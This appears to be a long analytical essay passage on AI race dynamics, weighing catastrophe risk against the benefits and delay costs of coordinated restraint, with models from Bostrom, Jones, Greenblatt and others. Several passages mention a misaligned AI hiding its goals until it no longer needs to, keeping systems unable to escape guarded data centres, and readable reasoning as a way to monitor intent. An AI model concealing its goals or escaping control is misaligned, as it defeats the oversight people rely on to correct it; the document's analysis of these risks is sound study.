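The mistake can also understate the case for restraint. With a 20 percent chance of restraint and a restraint risk of only 2 percent, an overall estimate of 25 percent implies a racing risk of about 31 percent. Restraint then lowers the risk by almost 29 percentage points, which is more than the overall estimate. If someone thinks that restraint is fairly likely and works very well, their overall estimate will be lower for that reason, and it would be wrong to cite that estimate as a reason not to bother with restraint.

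The arithmetic can also mislead because it gives the risk in the worlds where restraint happens, while a developer needs to compare the same world with and without restraint. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to make safe. If it is easy, there is no risk either way. If it is hard, racing brings a 50 percent risk and restraint a 20 percent risk. The developer's q is therefore 25 percent and its r is 10 percent. Now suppose governments impose restraint only after alarming accidents, which happen only in the hard case, and that they do so in 40 percent of hard cases. Every world with restraint is then a hard one, with a risk of 20 percent, while the risk in worlds without restraint averages about 19 percent. Restraint appears to make no difference, although it lowers the average risk by 15 points, from 25 percent to 10 percent. Asking a developer for q and r directly is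 therefore better than working them out from an overall estimate.

### How restraint could lower the risk

The most obvious benefit of restraint is time for safety research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the mid-2030s the two countries hold AI at about the level of the best human experts for some years. Companies run these systems in guarded data centres and use them to research alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Safety during this stage depends mainly on the systems being unable to escape, which would be unwise to rely on with superintelligence.

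Kokotajlo argues in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026) that a few months would not be enough for this work. A capable AI with the wrong goals may understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needs to, so developers cannot simply test for the failure and fix it. Researchers may also have to stop and redo training several times on the way to superintelligence, and each repeat would add to the delay. If he is right, a six-month pause would leave r close to q, while a ten-year slowdown might bring r far below q.

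Restraint can also lower the risk by making it less of a disadvantage for a developer to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) isolates this effect in a model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends. Each developer has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest developer wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e stands for enmity and runs from 0, when a developer doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as disaster.

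Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability, e is 0.5, and both developers know this. If the leader chooses full safety, the runner-up can overtake by dropping its own safety to just under 0.8. Winning is then worth almost 0.8 to the runner-up and losing is worth 0.5, so it overtakes. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety until overtaking stops being worthwhile, which happens at 0.4. At that point the runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, and it would get 0.2 from winning and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from losing. The leader's safety of 0.4 means a 60 percent risk of disaster, although both developers know exactly how dangerous the technology is. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

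More rivals raise the risk because the front-runner's lead tends to shrink. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average risk under Bova and colleagues' formula is 67 percent with two developers and 83 percent with five. Bova and colleagues use the model to study the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that developers pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If two developers with e at 1 pledged half, and valued those causes as much as their own profits, e would fall to 0.5 and the risk would fall from 67 to 42 percent, without anyone having to agree to a date or a speed limit.

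One real choice of this kind is whether to keep AI models reasoning in text that people can read. Many models reason this way before they answer, which lets people look for signs of bad intentions. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), expects that without a race, developers would have no reason to hurry towards more efficient forms of reasoning that people cannot read.

If every developer in the model chose full safety, the risk would be zero, because the model's only source of danger is cutting corners. It therefore explains well why q exceeds r but is a poor guide to the size of r. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can be higher when developers know more about their positions in the race. This is a reason for caution about agreements that make developers share information without limiting what they do with it.

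Restraint also gives institutions time to catch up. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the equipment two countries would need to check each other's data centres would take one or two years to get ready. In a fast race, AI could go from an ordinary political issue to something governments no longer control in about the same time. Laws and inspectors could stop a developer from using a plainly dangerous AI system, though they do not by themselves make the system safer.

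### How restraint could fail to lower the risk, or raise it

Bostrom lists fourteen ways that a pause, or the effort to bring one about, could do harm. One is that computing power and algorithms keep improving while the most advanced training stops. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these improvements at once, and AI may advance more suddenly and dangerously than it would have without the pause. People would also have had less practice living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control them any longer.

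The *AI 2040* plan is meant to deal with this by making progress reversible. Kokotajlo explains to 80,000 Hours that if the agreement collapsed, data centres built since it began would be destroyed, so that neither country could restart the race with ten or a hundred times its earlier computing power. Destroying data centres would not undo advances in algorithms, however. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another points out that the plan includes serious attempts to slow research on algorithms. The first reader would go further and restrict what researchers may tell one another, with Chinese and American officials present in each other's laboratories. A third commenter replies that both governments would then know of any such algorithm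 and could each run it in secret. The agreement would survive only if both feared the technology enough to leave it unused even when they could use it undetected.

A pause can also move development to worse places, such as the secret projects, less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states that Bostrom mentions. If a government exempts national security from the pause, work may shift to the armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. How serious this is depends on how much a secret project could do. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remainder would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. On those figures, a ten-year slowdown is fairly safe from cheating, but a thirty-year one is not. Alexander thinks the agreement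 collapsing is the bigger danger, since the last American–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired in 2026 and the Iran nuclear deal lasted only a few years.

The restraint risk also depends on when developers pause. Before advanced AI exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research, so Bostrom expects rapid progress in the first months. A pause at that point would lower the risk more than an equally long pause today. Pausing too early may also make the public less willing to support a second pause, if people think the first was pointless. But developers cannot arrange a late pause at short notice. If inspection equipment takes a year or two to prepare, someone has to start on it at least that long before a pause would be most useful.

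Several items on Bostrom's list do not belong in r. Unheeded warnings may discredit the people who gave them, and a campaign for a pause may lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. These harms come from asking for restraint and not getting it, and if anything they raise the racing risk. A temporary pause may also turn into a permanent ban. That possibility lowers the delay factor d, because a permanent ban would destroy the benefits of success. A pause also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced, such as pandemics. A developer can count this longer exposure in r or in d, but not both.

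A developer can also account for the chance that a pause begins and then goes wrong by taking a weighted average of the risks if it holds and if it collapses. Suppose the racing risk, q, is 29 percent, and a pause would cut it to 5 percent if it held but raise it to 40 percent if it collapsed. If the chance of collapse is one in four, the restraint risk, r, is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 40, or about 14 percent. The pause would stop lowering the risk only if its chance of collapse reached about 69 percent. If even a successful pause only cut the risk to 20 percent, that threshold would fall to 45 percent. Bostrom calls the ways a pause could backfire numerous and quite plausible but gives no probabilities for them, so his list is a reason to raise r but not to think it exceeds q.

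These odds depend on the design of the pause, so a developer needs to estimate the risk under restraint separately for each proposal. Bostrom thinks an international ban with effective inspections might avoid the shift to military work that a single government's ban could cause, but would also be more likely to become permanent. He is more hopeful about a short-term agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

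### Estimates for different amounts of coordination

A few researchers give separate figures. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes how much safety work is possible at different levels of political will and estimates the risk of an AI takeover at each. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled approach to very capable AI. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety and quickly hands work over to AI systems, with rougher methods. Plan D relies on a small team with limited computing power inside a company. Under Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The estimated risk rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E.

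Part of the 68-point gap in risk comes from safety effort that a developer could make during a race, rather than from restraint. Developers might race just as hard under Plan D as under Plan E, but the plans differ in whether anyone inside the company is seriously trying to make the technology safe. Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. A developer should therefore decide what kind of race it expects before choosing q for the inequality. It should use a lower q if it expects its rivals to keep capable safety teams than if it expects them to drop safety work altogether.

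Kokotajlo's figures allow a rough check of the formula. His group gives the *AI 2040* plan, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. With his overall estimate of 70 percent, these figures imply a risk of 73 to 84 percent if the plan does not happen. The calculation treats total catastrophe and an AI takeover as the same event. It also counts milder slowdowns as worlds without the plan, so if he thinks those would reduce the risk, his figure for an all-out race should be a little higher.

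Greenblatt and Kokotajlo both expect long, coordinated restraint to remove most of the risk, but their estimates of what would remain, 7 and 15 percent, are not far from the overall estimates that Amodei and Musk have given. A developer that set r, the risk with restraint, at zero would be more optimistic than one of the best-known advocates of restraint.

A pause may bring little benefit even when the estimate is high. The reader who worries about efficient algorithms puts the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98 percent if the large developers carry on roughly as they have. This reader thinks regulating the research without stopping it would hardly lower the risk, and wants a ban on new models instead. Given those beliefs, q and r are both close to 1, so a pause that ends with developers going ahead is little better than a race.

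## Weighing the loss in a catastrophe against the gain from success

Two developers can agree on every probability and still disagree about restraint, because the loss-to-gain ratio k depends on whose losses and gains each one counts. A developer that counts all future generations may estimate k at nearly 100, while one that counts only the lifespans of people now alive may estimate it at 0.03.

Philosophers and economists who study this question usually set the value of catastrophe at zero and measure upwards from there. Let P be the value of the present course on that scale and S the value of success. Catastrophe then costs P and success gains S − P, so k is P/(S − P). The break-even risk 1/(1 + k), above which a permanent stop is better than going ahead, becomes

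1 − P/S.

The break-even risk is 50 percent if success is worth twice as much as the present course, and about 9 percent if it is worth only a tenth more.

### Counting all future generations

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. To estimate how many people that could be, Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that ten billion people could live around each of the about ten trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. That makes 10²³ people at any one time, more than ten trillion times the eight billion now alive.

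On these figures, every second of delay in settling the stars loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny part of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Since 1 percent of even one billion years is 10 million years, he calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

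k would be enormous if humanity's long-term prospects were nearly as good without advanced AI as with it, because new medicines and higher incomes for people now alive are trivial next to the loss in a catastrophe. But humanity may also need success with AI to secure its long-term future, which would make k smaller. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom treats any permanent and drastic limit on what humanity can become as an existential disaster, so a civilisation that survives but never leaves Earth has lost almost as much as an extinct one. His 2026 paper adds that superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons, and that the danger from technologies other than AI seems likely to grow.

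The next table shows how much this matters by varying humanity's chance of a long and good future if nobody ever builds advanced AI. The chance if advanced AI succeeds stays at an assumed 95 percent.

| Chance of a long future without advanced AI | k | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 94 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 18 | 5.3% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 89% |

A developer that puts the chance at 90 percent and the racing risk at 10 percent would prefer a permanent stop. One that puts the chance at 50 percent would prefer that everyone race, even at a racing risk of 40 percent. Nobody can estimate these chances with much confidence, so two people who care equally about future generations may have very different values of k.

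A large k is easiest to defend if later generations could lift the stop once they knew how to build advanced AI safely. But such a stop is a very long pause, and someone who counts future generations loses almost nothing by pausing. Ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Concern for future generations therefore supports nearly any pause that lowers the risk, but it supports a permanent stop only when combined with confidence that humanity can do well without advanced AI.

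### Counting only people now alive

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist anyway, so the absence of later generations is not a loss in itself. *Astronomical Waste* noted that someone with this view has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom works through that comparison in his 2026 paper.

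Bostrom likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. About 170,000 people die every day, and on the present course everyone now alive will die too. He thinks this comparison fits better than the more common one with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is safe.

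His simplest model, called go/no-go, allows only two choices, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

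(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds when x is below about 97 percent.

Here P is 40 and S is 1,400. Catastrophe takes away 40 years and success adds 1,360, so k is about 0.03, and 1/(1 + k) is the same 97 percent. Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success raises remaining life expectancy only to 60 years. Catastrophe still takes away 40 years but success adds only 20, so k is 2 and the limit falls to 33 percent. If success also makes life better, each year after it counts for more and the limit rises.

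| Years left after success | Quality of those years | k | Highest worthwhile risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same as now | 0.03 | 97% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 0.01 | 99% |
| 60 | Same as now | 2 | 33% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 0.5 | 67% |
| 60 | Ten times as good | 0.07 | 93% |

Even smaller benefits would be enough at the risks that company heads have stated. At a risk of 10 percent, going ahead raises life expectancy if success would give people about 44.5 years instead of 40. At 25 percent, success would have to give them a little over 53. So someone who counts only years of life for people now alive can estimate the risk at 25 percent and still reject a permanent stop, without expecting anything close to immortality.

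Individuals differ widely from these averages. If success added 20 years to every life, the break-even risk would be 67 percent for someone with 10 years left and 25 percent for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and so should generally accept more risk than people who are young and comfortable.

The limits also assume that medicine would make little progress without advanced AI. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy to 50 years, the 33 percent limit would fall to 17 percent. One reader complains in the comments that the paper tests the effect of such a breakthrough but never estimates its likelihood. In the same discussion, Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but says that progress has been slow and that expensive treatments would not easily reach most of the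 world.

### How much extra wealth is worth

Advanced AI might also make people far richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction this would justify, and finds that the answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this rate by γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. For any γ above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a certain level.

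In Jones's first model, a society can use AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, so 10 percent growth is worth the risk. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

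How soon society should stop using the AI depends on γ. When γ is 1, it should stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss is 12 percent of consumption from the start, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up the yearly risks.

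Jones's second model is closer to a choice between going ahead and stopping for good. Society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and afterwards enjoys either growth of 10 percent a year or, in an extreme version, infinite consumption immediately. Even infinite consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2. If death has a value of 0 and a year of average American life today has a value of 6, a year with infinite wealth is worth only 7. The break-even risk would be 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent, if consumption otherwise stayed at today's level. But Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. That growth would provide half of the gain anyway, so the limit is only 7 percent.

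Longer lives change the result much more. Jones also considers an AI that halves the yearly risk of death, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the limits for growth of 10 percent a year and the k that each implies.

| γ | Limit, growth only | k | Limit, growth and longer lives | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 1.9 | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 19 | 29% | 2.4 |
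| 3 | 1.9% | 52 | 26.5% | 2.8 |

The ceiling on well-being limits the benefit of extra wealth but not of extra years of life. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are in the same units because both concern the chance of being alive. When γ is 2, doubling life expectancy would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent even if AI did nothing for growth, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from longer lives.

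A developer's k therefore depends heavily on what it expects success to bring. In Jones's model, if γ is 2 or more, a 10 percent risk is too high when AI brings only faster growth, but even a 25 percent risk is acceptable when AI also doubles life expectancy. Jones does not claim to settle whether society should shut AI down. His model leaves out safety research that could lower the risk, for example, and he notes that it may be best to delay using AI while such research continues.

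### Risk aversion and what else people value

Bostrom's go/no-go model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. He doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. His later models therefore make each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, based on studies of how people value length of life. Applying his middle setting to the simple model lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 to about 93 percent for a 1,400-year life, and from 33 to 26 percent for a 60-year one. This amount of risk aversion changes the limits much less than the choice between 60 and 1,400 years does.

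In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks most people are far more cautious. He expects that they would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question bizarre. He offers no survey, but his prediction is plausible. To refuse a 1 percent risk on grounds of lifespan alone, a person would have to value the 1,000-year life at most about 1 percent more than the present one, which means a k of at least 99. People who refuse seem more likely to be considering other things as well.

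Jan Kulveit, one of the critics who commented on Bostrom's paper, says that people want, among other things, their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agrees, but he thinks that concern for children favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also suggests that AI could help people understand a world whose technology is already a mystery to most of them. He leaves the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.

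The strength of that wish matters a great deal. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's post argues that it is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not regard extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another replies that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people now alive could expect happy lives. Both could be right, because people can care about humanity's future and still care more about their families.

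Suppose a person values the continuation of humanity as much as an extra 40 years of their own life. They lose this value only in a catastrophe, so it adds 40 to both P and S. If success brings 60 years of life, P rises to 80 and S to 100, and the break-even risk falls from 33 to 20 percent. If success brings 1,400 years, the break-even risk falls only from 97 to 94 percent. To lower it to 10 percent in the second case, the person would have to value humanity's continuation at about 12,200 years, or some 300 times the 40 years they have left. A modest concern for the future can therefore change the preference of someone who expects modest benefits, but it has little effect on someone who expects to live for centuries.

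The go/no-go model also treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom notes that the probability in his model could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. A critic has objected that hardly anyone would approve of killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. A 97 percent chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about later generations, since the survivors of a mass killing could rebuild. Jones likewise observes that many people think a risk of extinction is worse than an equal number of expected deaths, and that his limits would be lower if the model reflected this.

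Bostrom replies that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the expected numbers match. The killing would also leave some people with enormously more life than others, which matters to anyone who cares about equality of outcomes. More importantly, he says the model is meant to show only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that even his more elaborate models do not by themselves support any policy.

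Another criticism in the comments is that death may not be the worst outcome. Whoever controls a superintelligence might, for instance, hold everyone else in permanent servitude. A sceptic answers that nobody would need human labour once machines were better at everything, though cruelty does not require an economic motive. If a catastrophe were as bad as 40 years of ordinary life are good, the 33 percent limit would fall to 20 percent, but the 97 percent limit would fall only to 94 percent because the possible gain is so large.

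Several critics object to the person-affecting view itself. One points out that if earlier generations had adopted it, they might have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom says he would not defend the view as correct. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible outlook that gives weight to several moral theories, and that working out what each part implies is useful. Häggström finds this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and disown it when challenged.

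### Counting only the company or its leaders

A company that considers only its own value has yet another k. Most companies have limited liability, so shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to cover the company's remaining debts. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does only until it runs out of money, and no courts would exist after human extinction. The most the company can lose is therefore its own worth, however many people a catastrophe would kill.

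Suppose an AI company would be worth $100 billion if all developers stopped permanently. If all raced and nothing went wrong, it would be worth $1 trillion on average, allowing for the chance that it loses the race. The break-even risk is then 1 − 100/1,000, or 90 percent, and k is about 0.11. The calculation should use the company's value after a permanent stop, which may be far below its present market value because investors are already paying for the profits they expect from future AI. A company that decided this way would prefer that everyone race at any risk below 90 percent, and its leaders are unlikely to admit to an estimate higher than that.

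Its shareholders might disagree, even if they cared only about money. Consider a pension fund whose investments would be worth $100 billion after a permanent stop, including a $2 billion stake in the AI company. If a safe race raised that stake to $20 billion and left the rest unchanged, the total would be $118 billion. A catastrophe would destroy all of it, so racing and stopping would have the same expected value for the fund at a catastrophe risk of only about 15 percent.

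Company leaders would also die in an extinction, which gives them a reason for caution beyond their company's finances. But it doesn't necessarily make them as cautious as the public would want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Binder worries that better safety techniques could therefore increase the danger in some cases, presumably because they may lower the risk to a level that a selfish developer will accept but humanity should not.

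Money alone is unlikely to persuade a rich person to take such a gamble. On Jones's scale with γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6.9 out of a possible 7 to someone who consumes ten times as much as the average American, so even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 1.4 percent. A leader who accepts 10 or 25 percent for selfish reasons must be hoping for something else or value extra wealth more than this scale assumes.

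Bostrom mentions that people who take part in a successful launch may win exceptional profits and glory. Häggström thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than money does, though this is a guess about one man's motives. Suppose a leader has 40 good years left, success by anyone would add 20, and being first would be worth another 20. With an even chance of being first, success is worth 30 years on average, so k is 4/3 and the break-even risk is 43 percent. Without the glory it would be 33 percent, so in this example longer life contributes more to the break-even risk than glory does.

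### Whether the people at risk have agreed

All these calculations are based on what a developer or its leaders value, but almost everyone exposed to the risk has no part in the decision. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a developer should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

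Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, introduces the problem with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, including two members of the passenger's family. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the example doesn't isolate the role of consent, because the gain is also tiny. Someone with 40 years to live would lose about four million times as much time by dying as the jump would save, so it would be a terrible bet even if everyone in the car agreed to it. Consent matters more when the gamble appeals to only some of the people in the car, for example if one of them urgently needed a hospital.

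Kulveit makes a similar complaint about the comparison with surgery. A patient can refuse an operation, but in Bostrom's calculation a planner decides for everyone based on their life expectancy. Bostrom replies that an analysis of the risks can still help a patient who makes the final decision, and that such an analysis doesn't depend on who ought to decide about AI. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that is neither ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful for people to know which way to try to influence it.

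This reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not of acting on the result. A developer that accepts Häggström's condition would prefer mutual restraint until most people had agreed to the risk, even if its own k and catastrophe estimate favoured racing. Adjusting k in the inequality cannot represent that position, because the objection is to imposing a gamble on others, even a good one.

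## Counting the cost of delay and the effect of discounting

Most proposals ask developers to wait for a time and then go ahead. A longer wait lowers the restraint risk r, because safety researchers have more time, but it also lowers the delay factor d, because people lose more by waiting. To judge a pause, a developer therefore needs to know how fast r and d each fall as the wait gets longer.

### What waiting costs and what it buys

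The most direct harm from delay is that about 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, and they would miss everything that success might have given them. Those who survive the wait face other dangers, such as wars and pandemics. The benefits also start later, which matters to anyone who prefers to have them sooner. Let h be the yearly rate at which these effects together reduce the value of going ahead. If h is 0.05, a one-year wait reduces that value by about 5 percent. After t years, the fraction of the value that remains is d = e^(−ht).

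The benefits of waiting are safety progress and information. Let g be the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk, so that r is q × e^(−gt) after t years. Then g is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent in a year, and 0.693 if it falls by 50 percent.

Developers have little evidence on which to base g. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, so the available figures are judgements. In an example from the AI Futures Project, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors cap the risk each company may take. Gan treats that cap as equivalent to a 12-month pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) also assumes that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and applies the same proportional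 cut in accumulated danger to other starting risks. On this assumption, a year's pause lowers a 10 percent risk to 3.8 percent and a 25 percent risk to 10.1 percent, a fall of about 60 percent in each case. Bostrom calls a fall of 10 percent a year moderate, so the two values of g differ by a factor of almost nine.

### When some wait is better than none

Suppose everyone waits for a short time t before going ahead. The wait reduces the value of going ahead, which is 1 − q(1 + k), by a fraction ht. It also reduces the risk by qgt, and each unit of risk is worth 1 + k. The wait is therefore worthwhile when

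qg(1 + k) > h[1 − q(1 + k)].

Moving the last term to the left gives a simple test. Some wait is better than none when

q(1 + k)(g + h) > h.

Solved for q, the lowest risk worth any wait is

h/(g + h) × 1/(1 + k).

The second factor is the break-even risk for a permanent stop. The first factor is below 1 if safety work makes any progress, so a developer that rejects a permanent stop may still want a pause. If h is 0.05, g is 0.105 and k is 1, the developer would accept a permanent stop only at a risk above 50 percent, but would want some pause at any risk above 16 percent.

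If g and h stay constant, the developer should wait until the risk has fallen to this threshold, which takes ln(q/threshold)/g years. After that, another month of delay loses more value than the safety progress adds. A higher starting risk makes the wait longer but doesn't change the risk at which the developer should go ahead.

Binder's 2021 model gives a simpler version of the test. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes, h, until it builds an aligned superintelligence, and the only goal is to maximise the chance that it eventually builds one. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk. Safety here means the probability that deployment goes well, 1 − q, which rises by gq a year. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when gq/(1 − q) > h, which rearranges to q(g + h) > h.

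In Binder's model, a world that never builds superintelligence eventually goes extinct anyway, so a permanent stop is worth no more than a catastrophe. This corresponds to setting k to zero in the general test. If safety improves by 10 percent a year and the background risk is 0.1 percent, waiting is better than deploying at any AI risk above about 1 percent. If the background risk is 1 percent, the threshold is about 9 percent. A government that fears nuclear war would therefore deploy at a higher AI risk than one that feels secure.

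### Bostrom's waiting times

Bostrom's timing models add safety progress to his go/no-go comparison of 40 years of life with 1,400. Until launch, people now alive face a constant 2.5 percent yearly chance of death, which gives them an average of 40 more years, so h is 0.025 before discounting. Adding a discount rate of 3 percent raises h to 0.055. The table gives Bostrom's optimal waiting times when launching immediately carries a 20 percent risk.

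| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% rate, life twice as good after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |

The test reproduces these results. When risk falls by 10 percent a year and there is no discounting, h/(g + h) is 0.025/0.130, or 0.192. The break-even risk is 0.971, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above a threshold of 18.6 percent. Safety work takes about eight months to reduce the risk from 20 percent to that level. At a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold is 15.1 percent, which takes 2.6 years to reach. If life after success is also twice as good, the threshold is 24.7 percent, and since a 20 percent risk is already below that, the best choice is to launch immediately. The next table gives the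 threshold for every case.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 3% rate, life twice as good after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 61% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 25% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

With moderate safety progress, all three thresholds fall within the 10 to 25 percent range that company heads have stated. A developer whose estimate is 10 percent would not want to wait in any of the three cases, while one whose estimate is 25 percent would want to wait at least briefly in all of them. Both would want to wait if safety work halved the risk every year, and neither would if it removed only 1 percent a year. The estimate of g therefore matters more here than whether the catastrophe estimate is 10 or 25 percent.

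Fast safety progress makes waiting more attractive but also shortens the wait, because the work finishes sooner. Waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow. With no discounting, an 80 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year justifies a wait of about 14 years, while one that falls by 90 percent a year justifies less than two.

Bostrom's death rate probably overstates the harm of a short wait. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population, but he uses a rate of 2.5 percent. He applies the same rate every year, although most people now alive will die several decades from now. At 0.8 percent, the threshold without discounting falls from about 19 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. With discounting and a better life, it falls from 25 to about 16 percent. The rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correction strengthens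 the case for a short pause more than for a long one.

Risk aversion also lengthens the wait. At Bostrom's middle setting for risk aversion, a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year justifies a wait of 1.1 years, even if life after success is twice as good. The developer then launches at a risk of about 18 percent.

The number of deaths caused by waiting could also change as advanced AI approaches. Bostrom calculates that if doctors learned within five years to slow age-related decline by 90 percent, a 50-year wait would lead to as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years does now. But he thinks a sudden rise in death rates is more likely than a sudden fall. New medicines need long trials before they reach most people, while AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, or provoke a war, much sooner.

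### Why discounting can favour restraint

A discount rate measures how much less someone values a benefit because it comes later. At 3 percent a year, a good year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as one today. Bostrom's discount rate reflects a pure preference for sooner over later. The chance of dying before the benefit arrives is already part of h, so a developer that also included it in the discount rate would count it twice.

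Discounting favours racing in two respects. It raises h, so each year of delay loses more value, and it shrinks the losses to later generations. At a 3 percent rate, if humanity continued for ever at its present size and quality of life, its whole future would be worth only 33 present years. With Bostrom's death rate, the lives of people now alive account for 18 of those years.

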